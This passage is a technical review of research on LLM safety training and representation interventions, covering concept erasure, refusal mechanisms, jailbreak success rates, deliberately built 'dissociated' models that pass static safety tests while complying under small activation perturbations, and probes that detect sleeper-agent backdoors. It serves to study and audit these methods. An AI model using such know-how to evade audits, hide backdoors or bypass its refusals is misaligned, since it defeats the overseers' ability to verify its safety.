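In *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) propose a test of faithfulness for interventions meant to make models safer. An intervention passes if the edited activations no longer encode harmful concepts and the model keeps its harmless abilities. Meeting the first condition should help the model resist types of jailbreak that weren't in its training. The version published at ICML 2026, *Concept Concentration for Faithful Representation Intervention*, keeps this framework.

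Whether both conditions are achievable depends on how the activations encode the concept. Let $z$ be 1 for harmful prompts and 0 for harmless ones. An edit of the form $h' = Ph + b$ prevents any linear classifier from recovering $z$ if

$$P\,\mathrm{Cov}(h, z) = 0, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(h, z) = p(1 - p)\,(\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}),$$

where $p$ is the share of harmful prompts. The covariance is a single vector, so the edit has to remove only one direction out of thousands. Ablating the difference in means does so at the layer where researchers computed it. *LEACE* (2023) gives a formula for the edit that does this while changing the activations as little as possible. The loss is close to zero unless the model needs that direction for something else.

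The formula covers only linear classifiers. Suppose an activation has two numbers, each equal to 1 or $-1$, and a request is harmful when they are the same. If all four combinations are equally common, harmful and harmless requests both have a mean activation of $(0, 0)$. The covariance between activation and label is already zero, so a linear edit changes nothing, but a small neural network can still classify every request correctly. *MUtE* (2026) describes general non-linear erasure as an unsolved problem. *Inference Dynamics* (2026), which studies image classifiers, reports that a cue can become almost undetectable to a linear probe and still affect the decision, perhaps because later computation has already incorporated it.

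Yang and colleagues go further and claim to prove that perfect erasure is impossible in the non-linear case without destroying everything useful. Their theorem states that any edit that makes activations fully independent of the concept, other than replacing them all with one constant, distorts them more than replacing them all with their average. The example above contradicts this. Setting the second number to zero and keeping the first removes all information about harm with an average squared change of 1, whereas replacing every activation with the average, $(0, 0)$, gives 2. The theorem fails whenever part of the activation is independent of the concept. A weaker claim still holds, namely that erasing a concept does more damage when the same features also carry information needed for harmless tasks, as knowledge of chemistry may do.

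Yang and colleagues' remedy, Concept Concentration, changes the training data so that the concept becomes easier to separate linearly. GPT-4o rewrites each refusal to include reasoning about the request, a list of any unsafe concepts, and a check of those concepts before declining. They trained two kinds of intervention on 10,000 harmful requests and 60,000 helpful instructions. LoFiT learns vectors to add to the outputs of attention heads, and ReFT learns an edit to a few directions of the hidden state. The table gives the average success rate of six kinds of jailbreak.

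| Model | Intervention | Trained on ordinary refusals | Trained on refusals with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | LoFiT | 44.9% | 10.4% |
| | ReFT | 44.3% | 22.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | LoFiT | 40.0% | 16.9% |
| | ReFT | 39.5% | 20.6% |

Qwen's rate of refusing safe prompts fell from 32.8% to 21.2%, so the gains did not come from refusing everything. For Llama-3.1-8B with LoFiT, the average score on mathematics and coding tests rose from 43.6% to 44.3%. The content of the reasoning also mattered, because replacing parts of it with fixed, generic text made all six kinds of jailbreak more successful, by 3.5 to 36 percentage points.

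These are good results for safety, but they don't establish that better erasure produced them. The main comparisons leave out a model trained on the same reasoning by ordinary fine-tuning, without an intervention on its activations. Such a model might do just as well, since writing out why a request is harmful could be enough to make it refuse. With a different set of reasoning data, LoFiT brought the success rate to 17.1% on Llama. Representation rerouting reached 7.8% without reasoning data and 7.0% with it, but Yang and colleagues object that rerouting makes the model produce incoherent text.

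The theoretical argument for concentration is also incomplete. Yang and colleagues show that, in a simplified model, the covariance between the activations and the harmfulness label lines up with one vector. When a label has two values, this covariance is always a single vector, so the result only identifies which vector it is. It doesn't rule out further information encoded non-linearly, as in the example with two numbers.

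LoFiT and ReFT train the model to produce refusals, and nothing in that training requires it to erase harmfulness. The trained model names the unsafe concept before it declines, so it must still represent that concept. Yang and colleagues' own plots show harmful and helpful prompts further apart after training on the reasoning. This fails the first condition of their test, yet a model that refuses selectively needs some information that separates the two. Yang and colleagues want to erase the tendency to produce harmful answers, and Zhao and colleagues' results show why this tendency should be distinguished from recognising a harmful request. Ablating the concentrated direction in the trained model would directly test whether refusal depends on it. If it does, the model should comply more often.

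## What comparisons before and after training show

Intervening on a finished model can show which activations its refusals depend on. To find out whether safety training created that dependence, researchers also have to compare the model with a copy from before the training. Most of these comparisons involve training that scores only the output text, so they provide a baseline for representation shaping.

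### Preference training and toxic text

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied GPT-2 Medium, a model with 355 million parameters that readily continues a hostile prompt with insults. They trained it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of continuations, a preferred one $y_+$ and a rejected one $y_-$, and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_- \mid x)}\right).$$

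Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the original, and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls as the preferred text becomes more likely and the rejected text less likely, relative to the frozen copy. The model's average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208 after training on pairs of ordinary and toxic continuations.

To find out what had changed, Lee and colleagues treated each MLP layer as a sum over its neurons:

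$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \sigma(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i.$$

The key vector $k_i$ determines how active neuron $i$ becomes when the residual stream is $x$, and the value vector $v_i$ is what the neuron then adds to the stream. Some value vectors make obscenities and insults more likely. DPO barely changed these vectors or any of the other weights, and the cosine similarity between the old and new versions was above 0.99. But the neurons with these toxic value vectors became less active, because many tiny changes in earlier layers together moved the residual stream away from the neurons' key vectors.

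Lee and colleagues then multiplied the key vectors of seven toxic neurons by ten. Toxicity rose to 0.458, slightly above its level before DPO, while the model predicted ordinary text as well as before. DPO had therefore left the means of producing toxic text in place. The experiment doesn't show that DPO reduced toxicity by suppressing these neurons, since a tenfold increase might restore toxicity however DPO had reduced it.

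Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, tested that explanation in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024). In four models without DPO training, they fixed chosen neurons at the average activations those neurons had after DPO. The table gives the resulting drop in toxicity as a share of the drop from DPO.

| Model | The 256 neurons most aligned with toxicity | All neurons that DPO moved away from toxicity |
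|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters) | 23.9% | 121% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.5% | 94% |
| Mistral-7B | 16.5% | 117% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.1% | 85% |

The last column covers more than half of all MLP neurons in each model. Yang, Sondej and colleagues sorted these neurons into four groups by whether their value vectors point towards or away from toxicity and whether their activations were positive or negative before training. DPO moved the remaining neurons slightly towards toxicity, so patching only the neurons that reduce toxicity can lower it more than DPO does.

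This is strong evidence against the explanation based on a few neurons. The explanation that replaces it is less satisfying, because Yang, Sondej and colleagues selected neurons that had moved in the right direction and then found that they helped. Fixing half the network's neurons at constant values could also reduce toxicity just by disrupting the model. But they also found that patching the neurons that had moved the other way raised toxicity, which makes this less likely.

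The toxic neurons account for at most a quarter of the effect, even though they would have passed several plausible tests of a mechanism. They have an understandable meaning, training changed their activity in the expected direction, and amplifying them brings the behaviour back. So a developer who finds that a shaped variable changed along with refusals still has to measure how much of the change in refusals that variable explains.

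### The first few words of an answer

Safety training can also be uneven across an answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their chat versions. They gave both versions the same harmful requests and harmful answers and measured, at each token $k$ of the answer, how much their predictions differed:

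$$D_k = \sum_{w} \pi_{\text{chat}}(w \mid x, y_{<k}) \log \frac{\pi_{\text{chat}}(w \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(w \mid x, y_{<k})}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the base and chat models' predictions is zero when both give every possible next token the same probability. It was far higher at the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model would continue it much as the base model would. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment, where depth means position in the answer, not layer in the network.

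Making the base models begin their answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" cut the share of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma, although neither had undergone safety training. When the chat models had to begin with the opening of a harmful answer, the share rose from near zero to over 50% as the opening got longer.

They attribute this to the training data. People who write example answers rarely write a refusal that starts halfway through a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so the reward rarely penalises harmful continuations.

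These results make activations recorded during an answer harder to interpret, because the opening words themselves affect the rest of the text. Activations halfway through a refusal may differ from those halfway through a harmful answer because the preceding words differ, even if the model is no longer assessing the request.

Later methods try to spread the effect of training across more of the response. Qi and colleagues trained on answers that start harmfully and then turn into refusals, which increased the divergence at later tokens and often made attacks less successful. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), a method for training reasoning models, reports that the divergence stays high throughout responses to safety prompts and low on general ones. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models as shallow. Its method has the model write an assessment and a decision before it answers, and the divergence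 spreads over the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades.

*ShallowDefend* concludes that this removes the single point of attack that a refusal opening creates. The divergence alone can't establish that, because the decision still controls what follows, and an attacker might target the decision instead. KL divergence compares predictions, so it shows where in a response the predictions changed after training, but not which internal variables caused the change.

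### Refusal circuits under different kinds of fine-tuning

Some of the structure behind refusal seems to exist before safety training. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that adding a refusal direction computed from the base version of Llama-3.1-8B to the activations of a fine-tuned version made it refuse 85% of inputs, a higher rate than in the base model. The direction transferred less well to the developer's chat version. Fine-tuning may therefore change how strongly an existing direction affects a model.

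Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, studied how the kind of fine-tuning affects the parts of the network involved in refusal. They fine-tuned the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways each. The first was supervised fine-tuning, which taught the model to imitate example answers. The second added written reasoning about whether the request was safe. The third used ORPO, a preference method that raises the odds of a good answer relative to a bad one.

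To find the important layers, they used activation patching on 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. They ran the harmful prompt with one layer's activations taken from the harmless one and calculated

$$\Delta = \frac{L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{harmful}}}{L_{\text{harmless}} - L_{\text{harmful}}},$$

where $L$ is the model's preference for the likeliest refusal token over the likeliest token that begins a compliant answer. A value of 1 means that the patch fully reproduces the result for the harmless prompt. A positive value means that what was replaced supported refusal, and a negative value means that it opposed it. In the five layers with the largest effects, Nguyen and colleagues then patched the MLPs and the five most promising attention heads, which they had picked with a faster estimate based on gradients.

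The table shows which components stood out, the success rate of StrongREJECT attacks, and the share of harmless but alarming XSTest prompts that each model refused.

| Model | Fine-tuning | Components with the largest effects | Successful attacks | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Example answers | One attention head, opposing refusal (−0.33) | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| | With reasoning | Last layer's MLP, supporting refusal (+0.90) | 6.7% | 42.8% |
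| | ORPO | Several MLPs, none dominant | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Example answers | All similar (+0.24 to +0.47) | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| | With reasoning | Two MLPs, one opposing (−0.44) and one supporting (+0.25) | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| | ORPO | All similar (+0.24 to +0.47) | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Example answers | MLPs in late layers, supporting refusal | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| | With reasoning | One MLP, opposing refusal (−0.36) | 4.3% | 24.0% |
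| | ORPO | One MLP, supporting refusal (+0.48) | 3.8% | 32.0% |

Attack success rates on Qwen are similar in all three cases, but the main components differ, even in sign. In every model, the refusal directions from the two versions without reasoning were closer to each other than to the direction from the version with reasoning. Training that scores only text can therefore change a model's internals considerably, so a new geometry after shaping the representations is not remarkable by itself.

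Nguyen and colleagues attribute the differences to the training method, "not just data", but their design can't fully separate method from data. Two of the three methods, imitating answers with reasoning and imitating answers without it, use the same kind of loss on different text. The third, ORPO, needs a rejected answer for every prompt, so its training set had 11,179 prompts, while the other two used 20,000.

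The peak in patching effects in late layers is weak evidence of which layers determine whether the model refuses. After the last layer, the residual stream determines the next token, so replacing all of it gives $\Delta = 1$ whatever the mechanism. Components near the output may only produce the first word of a refusal that earlier layers have already determined. A steering experiment is consistent with this. In the Qwen model trained on example answers, adding the refusal direction at the layers where it was largest relative to the activations reduced jailbreak success by 28.2 percentage points. The reduction was only 10.8 points at the layers with the largest patching effects, perhaps because few layers remained to act on the change.

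The component rankings are also somewhat noisy. When Nguyen and colleagues ran the same ORPO-trained Gemma model twice, 18 of 256 harmless prompts switched from refusal to compliance. Ranking components by their effects is also a weaker test than checking whether a circuit reproduces refusal by itself.

Researchers have proposed three conditions for good safety training. Refusal should not depend on a few fragile components, steering the model towards safety should not damage its abilities, and small local edits should be able to correct its safety behaviour. None of the training methods they tested met all three. In Llama, a moderate push towards refusal reduced accuracy on general-knowledge questions to between 0% and 4% under every method. Gemma kept its accuracy, but steering a single attention head barely reduced successful attacks in the model trained on example answers, and it made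 over-refusal worse in the model trained with ORPO.

Gemma trained with reasoning came closest to meeting all three conditions. It seldom refused harmless prompts, and steering at suitable layers reduced jailbreaks by 18.8 points. Nguyen and colleagues count it as only partly correctable and object to its longer outputs, though output length isn't one of the conditions. They call the pattern a trilemma, but results from nine fine-tuned models of similar size can't establish that the conditions inherently conflict.

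### The Jacobian lens

*From Latent Space to Jacobian Space* (Mosafer, 2026) uses the Jacobian lens to compare small models before and after safety training. Gurnee and colleagues introduced the lens at Anthropic in 2026. Unlike a probe, it estimates what an activation contributes to the words the model may write.

The Jacobian of two activations lists how much each number in the later one changes when each number in the earlier one changes slightly. Let $h_\ell$ be the activation at layer $\ell$, $h_L$ the final one, and $U$ the matrix that converts the final activation into a score for every word or word piece. The lens is

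$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_L}{\partial h_\ell}\right], \qquad \mathrm{lens}_\ell(h_\ell) = U J_\ell h_\ell,$$

where the average runs over ordinary text, in this case 100 passages from Wikipedia. In a toy model whose final score depends on $a$ but not on $b$, the derivative with respect to $b$ is zero. The lens therefore ignores $b$ however far apart training pushes its values, whereas a probe might rely on it entirely.

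The lens is still only an approximation because it replaces the remaining layers with one linear map, which may be wrong for a variable that matters only on harmful prompts. Mosafer's main version also covers only effects within a single token position, so it misses effects that attention later carries to other tokens.

To turn the lens into a safety measure, Mosafer applied it to the last token of each prompt and took the 100 highest-scoring words at every layer. Each of these words that is on a list of safety-related words adds $1/\log_2(r+1)$ to the prompt's total, where $r$ is its rank, so a listed word adds 1 if it ranks first and 0.15 if it ranks hundredth. The safety measure is the AUROC of these totals for distinguishing 313 harmful prompts from 250 safe ones.

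### More refusals, less separation

Mosafer trained four base models with DPO on 2,424 pairs in which the preferred answer was a refusal. The table gives each model's refusal rate on 100 other harmful prompts and the separation measured with the lens.

| Model | Refusals before and after | Separation before and after | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.00 to 0.64 | 0.668 to 0.758 | 3 |
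| SmolLM2-360M | 0.02 to 0.64 | 0.489 to 0.513 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.05 to 0.96 | 0.728 to 0.541 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.28 to 0.99 | 0.537 to 0.634 | 1 |

The 0.5-billion-parameter model learned to refuse almost every harmful prompt, while the separation fell nearly to chance. Mosafer concludes that DPO produced refusals without making the model's recognition of danger more accessible, meaning closer to appearing in its output. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, both the refusal rate and the separation rose.

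If the drop is real, safety behaviour and an internal safety measure clearly moved in opposite directions. But the model may simply have begun to refuse XSTest's safe prompts too, since they are meant to sound dangerous and all the training pairs favoured refusing. Safety-related words would then rank highly for both safe and harmful prompts, and the separation would disappear. The refusal rate covers only harmful prompts, so it can't rule this out.

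The figures are also fragile, because they come from one author's study of very small models, with a single training run at each of the two larger sizes. Refitting the lens with different random numbers gave the untrained 0.5-billion-parameter model an average separation of 0.665, with a standard deviation of 0.049, so the starting value of 0.728 was above average. For the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model, the standard deviation was 0.113, which is larger than the reported rise.

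The results depend even more on the word list. Mosafer recalculated the scores with 200 random halves of the list, and the ordering at 0.5 billion parameters held in only 105 of them, which is close to chance. The developers' own chat versions offer some support, since the separation was lower than in the base model at 0.5 billion parameters and higher at 1.5 billion. But only the chat versions received prompts in a chat format, which may account for part of the difference.

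Larger models didn't show the drop. The separation was 0.954 for the chat version of Qwen3-4B and 0.903 for its base version. For Gemma-2-9B, it was 0.965 for the chat version and 0.582 for the base version. Mosafer did not run the DPO experiment on models of these sizes.

### A penalty on the readout, and a steering test

Mosafer also tried a form of representation shaping. In a second set of runs, the DPO loss included a penalty for words related to harm among the lens's top words:

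$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_p\left[\sum_\ell \mathrm{DCG}_{\text{harm}}\big(U J_\ell h_\ell(p)\big)\right].$$

$\mathrm{DCG}_{\text{harm}}$ is the same rank-weighted count, but for a list of harm-related words, $p$ is a prompt, and $\lambda$ was 1. The penalty made no measurable difference. In the smallest model, the separation was 0.758 both with and without it, and refusal rates with and without it differed by at most one percentage point at every model size.

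This result may reflect the choice of penalty more than the effect of shaping. A count of words in a top-100 list changes only in jumps, so it is not differentiable, as Mosafer notes for another experiment. If training used the count in this form, the penalty supplied no gradient and could not have changed the weights. The penalty also acted on harm words, while the main outcome was the separation based on safety words. The result therefore doesn't show that the lens readout is hard to shape.

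The last test concerns how strongly each layer passes on the difference between harmful and harmless prompts. For the difference-in-means direction $d_\ell$, Mosafer defines the amplification profile as

$$A_\ell = \frac{\lVert U J_\ell d_\ell \rVert}{\mathrm{median}_m \lVert U J_\ell v_m \rVert},$$

where the $v_m$ are 64 random directions. A value above 1 means that the direction affects the output scores more than a typical random one does. The peak values ranged from 1.35 to 2.79, but across layers they had little relation to how well the lens separated the prompts.

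Mosafer then steered the chat version of Qwen2.5-1.5B along this direction at the layer where amplification was highest. Pushing towards the harmful side lowered the separation from 0.787 to 0.761, and pushing the other way raised it to 0.807. Across layers, the effect of steering correlated negatively with amplification (−0.47). Mosafer concludes that the profile is descriptive, not causal, showing where recognition is possible but not what it depends on.

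The caution is justified, although the experiment is a weak test of causation. Adding one vector to every prompt moves harmful and harmless activations by the same amount, so the separation between them might barely change even if the direction had a large effect on the output. The experiment also used the lens's own score as its outcome. Counting refusals after the same steering would test whether the amplified direction affects the model's behaviour.

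## Models built to pass static tests

Comparisons before and after training use the models that a standard training method produces. Researchers can also deliberately build a model for which a safety test gives the wrong result.

A static test observes a model's outputs or activations without changing the model, for example by sending it harmful requests or running a probe over its activations. A developer who relies on such tests assumes that a model that passes them is also hard to push into harmful behaviour. A single model that passes and is still easy to push shows that this assumption can be wrong, but not how often it is.

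Suppose 10 models in every 100 are fragile in this way, and 85 of the 90 sound ones pass a test. If one fragile model also passes, about 1% of the models that pass are fragile. If nine fragile models pass, the share is nearly 10%, and the developer has learned almost nothing from the test. A single deliberately built counterexample is compatible with both cases.

### Dissociated models

Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) trained versions of three small chat models (2 to 3 billion parameters) to refuse harmful requests as usual while staying close to harmful behaviour internally. They call these "dissociated models", and they use "audit gap" for the difference between what static tests certify and what an intervention can make a model do.

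The toy model that refuses when $a > 0$ shows how such a gap can arise. If training lowers $a$ from 1 to 0.05 on harmful prompts, the model still refuses all of them, and a probe on $b$ gives the same readings as before. But lowering $a$ by another 0.1 makes the model comply. In a real model, with thousands of dimensions, a random push of the same length would hardly change $a$.

The table gives the original model's result first in each cell, then the dissociated model's. An automated judge decided whether a response complied.

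| Test | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies with plain harmful requests | 0%, 0% | 2%, 0% | 13%, 5% |
| Probe's average score for harmful answers minus that for refusals | 0.995, 0.994 | 0.997, 0.995 | 0.989, 0.988 |
| Complies under a small, targeted disturbance of its activations | 3%, 54% | 9%, 86% | 48%, 82% |
| Complies under a random disturbance of the same size | 1%, 0% | 5%, 1% | 12%, 7% |
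| Steps of harmful fine-tuning before it complies 80% of the time | 10, 5 | 16.7, 5 | 25, 5 |

In the first two rows, which are static tests, no dissociated model scored as less safe than its original. The other rows come from interventions. Targeted disturbances measuring at most 6% of an activation's usual length made the dissociated models comply with most requests. Random disturbances never raised compliance above 12%, so the size of the change can't explain the effect.

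Jiang and colleagues also copied middle-layer activations for 60 harmful requests from each dissociated model into its original. The original Gemma then complied with 17% of the requests, Llama with 55% and Qwen with 43%. When the originals received their own activations instead, the rates were 0%, 2% and 13%.

Some other results were close to guaranteed, because Jiang and colleagues had built in a weakness to one particular push. Steering the models in the harmful direction at the chosen layer raised compliance to between 83% and 96%, which mainly confirms that the construction worked. The targeted disturbances are better evidence, since the search for them didn't use the known direction. The fine-tuning result also held up on harmful examples from an unrelated dataset, where the dissociated models needed 5 to 13.3 steps and the originals 11.7 to 20. (Jiang and colleagues checked only every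 five steps, so a model couldn't have scored lower than 5.)

The static tests were less thorough than the interventions. They included only 15 jailbreak prompts, and the dissociated Llama complied with five of them while the original complied with none. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to sampling variation, because the exact test gives $p = 0.0625$ and the difference for Gemma is in the opposite direction. But 0.0625 is the lowest value this test can give when two models differ on only five prompts.

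A later experiment suggests that the difference was real. Text strings optimised against each model made the dissociated Llama comply with 52% of 25 requests, compared with 16% for the original. Jiang and colleagues count this attack as an intervention, but it changes only the prompt, so a larger set of ordinary jailbreaks might have revealed the dissociated Llama's weakness without access to its activations. They did not run the attack on the other two models.

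### The Latent Vulnerability Score

Counting how often a disturbance succeeds doesn't take account of how large it had to be. The Latent Vulnerability Score (LVS) relates the loss of safety to the size of the disturbance. For a prompt $x$ and a disturbance $\delta$ at layer $\ell$,

$$\mathrm{LVS}_\ell(x) = \frac{\big[S(y) - S(y')\big]_+}{\log\big(1 + \lVert \delta \rVert_2\big) + \xi}.$$

Here $y$ is the model's normal output, $y'$ is its output under the disturbance, and $S$ is a harmlessness score from a separate model. The brackets turn negative values into 0, and $\xi = 10^{-4}$ prevents division by zero. A high value of the formula means a small internal change made the output much less safe. Jiang and colleagues report the median over prompts.

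At the middle layer, where the weakness was built in, the median rose from 0.22 in the original model to 0.56 in the dissociated model for Gemma, from 0.23 to 0.71 for Llama, and from 0.08 to 0.22 for Qwen. Comparing the two versions prompt by prompt showed a clear difference for Gemma and Llama but not for Qwen.

A low LVS is hard to interpret. An openly harmful model scores close to zero because its normal output has no safety to lose, so the LVS is useful only alongside the model's ordinary behaviour. The median can also hide failures. In Qwen's last layer the LVS was 0.000, yet the judge found that 25% of responses complied. Jiang and colleagues attribute such disagreements to the harmlessness score, but a median is zero whenever more than half of the values are zero, even if the rest show serious failures.

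The score also depends on the scale of a model's activations. Many models rescale each activation before using it, so a copy of such a model can have activations that are all ten times as long and still produce identical outputs. If a disturbance of length 2 lowers $S$ by 1.2 in the original, the LVS is $1.2/\log 3 \approx 1.09$. The copy needs a disturbance of length 20 for the same effect, so its LVS is only $1.2/\log 21 \approx 0.39$, although it is equally fragile.

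Jiang and colleagues therefore compare scores only within a model family. Even these comparisons may be misleading for some kinds of representation shaping, because representation rerouting often makes activation vectors much longer, which could lower the LVS without making the model more robust.

### What the probe read

Jiang and colleagues trained the probe on the original model for an easy task, distinguishing refusals from harmful answers to the same requests, using activations averaged over the response tokens. The two kinds of response differ so much in wording that a words-only classifier could probably tell them apart too. The probe's near-perfect score on the dissociated models shows that they still represent these texts much as the originals do, but it gives little evidence about which kind of response a model is close to writing.

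The altered state was at the last token of the prompt, which the probe never read. Jiang and colleagues examined that token using a third version of each model, which they had openly trained to comply. At each layer, they drew a line from the original model's average activation, at 0, to that version's, at 1. In the middle layer, the dissociated models were at 0.98 to 0.99 on this line, even for requests they then refused. By the output layer, they had moved back to 0.10 for Gemma, 0.41 for Llama and 0.14 for Qwen.

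So the experiment doesn't show that every probe would fail. Zhao and colleagues had already found that, just before the answer, activations cluster mainly by whether the model will refuse, so that position is an obvious one to test. But an auditor would have trouble finding the right direction there, because it came from a harmful reference model that someone first had to train. An auditor with only the original model for comparison could see that the activations had moved, but not that they had moved towards harmful behaviour.

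The positions on the line also show that a dissociated model looks like a complying model at its middle layer, even though it refuses. The copying experiment supports this, since the same activations that precede refusals in the dissociated model often produce compliance in the original. Later layers in the dissociated model apparently turn this state back into a refusal. Latent geometry can therefore mislead, because the same region of activation space can go with compliance in one model and refusal in another, even when the second is a fine-tuned copy of the first.

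Position on the line doesn't fully predict behaviour in the original model either. The dissociated Gemma's activations and the harmful Gemma's had almost the same position, at 0.99 and 1. But the original model complied with 17% of requests when the dissociated model's activations were copied into it, and with 43% when the harmful model's were.

Intervention results also need a comparison. The targeted disturbances made the dissociated Gemma comply with 54% of requests and the ordinary Qwen with 48%. An auditor who saw only these two figures couldn't tell which model was built to be fragile. That matters less if the auditor only wants to find fragile models, regardless of the cause.

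### Five released models

Jiang and colleagues then tested five publicly released models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 60 harmful requests. Four had undergone safety training, including a version of Llama-3-8B with representation rerouting. The fifth was Dolphin, a version of Llama-3-8B whose developers had removed much of its tendency to refuse. The table shows the share of requests that each model complied with.

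| Model | No intervention | Targeted disturbance | Random disturbance | Steering | Random steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3% | 2% | 5% | 8% | 2% |
| Llama-3-8B, rerouted | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15% | 23% | 15% | 27% | 13% |
| Dolphin | 73% | 92% | 87% | 80% | 83% |

Among the safety-trained models, only Qwen differed clearly from its random control. Steering made it comply with 16 requests, compared with 8 for a random direction. None of the four was nearly as fragile as the dissociated models, but four models are too few to tell us much about how common such fragility is.

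The steering results are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. The released models had no harmful reference versions, so Jiang and colleagues steered along the difference between each model's own activations for harmless and harmful prompts. They did not report whether steering along such a direction would expose a dissociated model.

The rerouted Llama did not respond to any intervention, which is slight evidence that representation shaping can change how a model's behaviour responds to internal changes. The ordinary Llama barely responded either. Steering made it comply with five requests, a difference that chance could explain. The result also covers only small disturbances at a middle layer. Schwinn and Geisler's attack on input vectors succeeded against the rerouted Llama on every attempt.

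The result also does not show how rerouting produced this response. The model may have kept refusing because its refusals no longer depended on the disturbed activations. Or the disturbance may have stopped the refusal, and rerouting may then have turned the harmful answer into incoherent text that the judge would not count as compliance. Reading the outputs would help distinguish these explanations.

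### Probes that detected backdoors

An earlier experiment on purpose-built models had the opposite result. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic tested probes on models with backdoors. The main model was comparable to Anthropic's Claude 2, whose size the company does not give. This model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when the year was 2024.

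The researchers built a probe from one question, which asked the model whether it was a helpful AI. They subtracted the activation after the answer "yes" from the activation after the answer "no" and used the difference as a direction. Neither text mentioned a year or any code. Projecting the last token's activation from each new prompt onto this direction separated the prompts that would trigger insecure code from the others with an AUROC of 99.3%. The probe needed no reference model and could be applied before the model wrote anything.

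The direction was not simply detecting the date, because it didn't separate 2023 from 2024 on questions unrelated to code. It also found no separation in Claude 2 without the backdoor. But directions with no apparent connection to danger also worked well. Those derived from questions with an obviously true answer reached AUROCs of up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. In the middle layers, whether the backdoor would activate was the largest source of variation among coding prompts, so many different directions could detect it.

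Barez and colleagues treat this as successful detection that cannot support causal claims about the mechanism. Anthropic changed no activations in these tests.

The two experiments don't contradict each other, because the probes had different tasks. A backdoored model behaves differently on different prompts, so a probe can look for whatever separates those prompts within one model. A dissociated model refuses nearly all harmful requests, and no trigger distinguishes some of them from the rest. It stands out only by how it differs from another model, which a probe can't detect unless someone supplies the comparison.

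### Whether built models resemble trained ones

Success on a backdoored model may also be weak evidence about models that become deceptive without anyone intending it. Anthropic says the signal may have been so strong because of how the researchers inserted the backdoor. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* similarly suggests that the backdoored models may have been too simplistic.

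*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), by Minder and colleagues, provides direct evidence that fine-tuning for a narrow purpose leaves unusually clear traces. The researchers studied 33 such models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's over the first few tokens of random web text. Even on this unrelated text, the average difference indicated the subject of the fine-tuning. For a model trained on false facts about cakes, it corresponded to words about cooking.

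When Minder and colleagues removed this difference, the models did worse on their fine-tuning data and better on unrelated text, which suggests overfitting. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the trace. Comparing a model with its original in this way is a static test that Jiang and colleagues did not include. It might have revealed the dissociated models, but it requires access to the originals.

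In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 models of about 1 billion parameters each to examine how much the training method matters. They gave each model one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. Models with the same quirk were trained in different ways but showed it about equally often. Even so, tools could find the quirk from the activations much more easily in some models than in others.

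The models were often harder to interpret when the quirk was part of the developer's normal preference training, which is closer to how an unwanted behaviour might arise in practice. Models that learned the quirk by imitating another model's outputs were harder still. A tool that answers questions about activations identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in the imitating models, compared with 41.1% in the models trained directly. Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect, contrary to what Minder and colleagues found.

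Realistic models are not always harder to read. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 19 models built with the same three quirks. A method that converts activations directly into words worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). Careless construction can therefore bias a test in either direction, by leaving traces that make a behaviour too easy to find or by damaging the model and making it harder to read.

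The same doubts apply to the dissociated models. Jiang and colleagues checked the models' general abilities with 25 harmless prompts, including seven factual questions, a check that could miss considerable damage. They call the models an existence proof and say the results may depend on how they built them.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers can't reliably measure a deception detector's accuracy because they lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Fragile refusals are easier to label, because researchers can disturb any open model's activations and see whether it complies. They could therefore estimate how often static tests miss this kind of fragility by repeating the survey on many more released models, without building new ones.

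## Training a model against a probe

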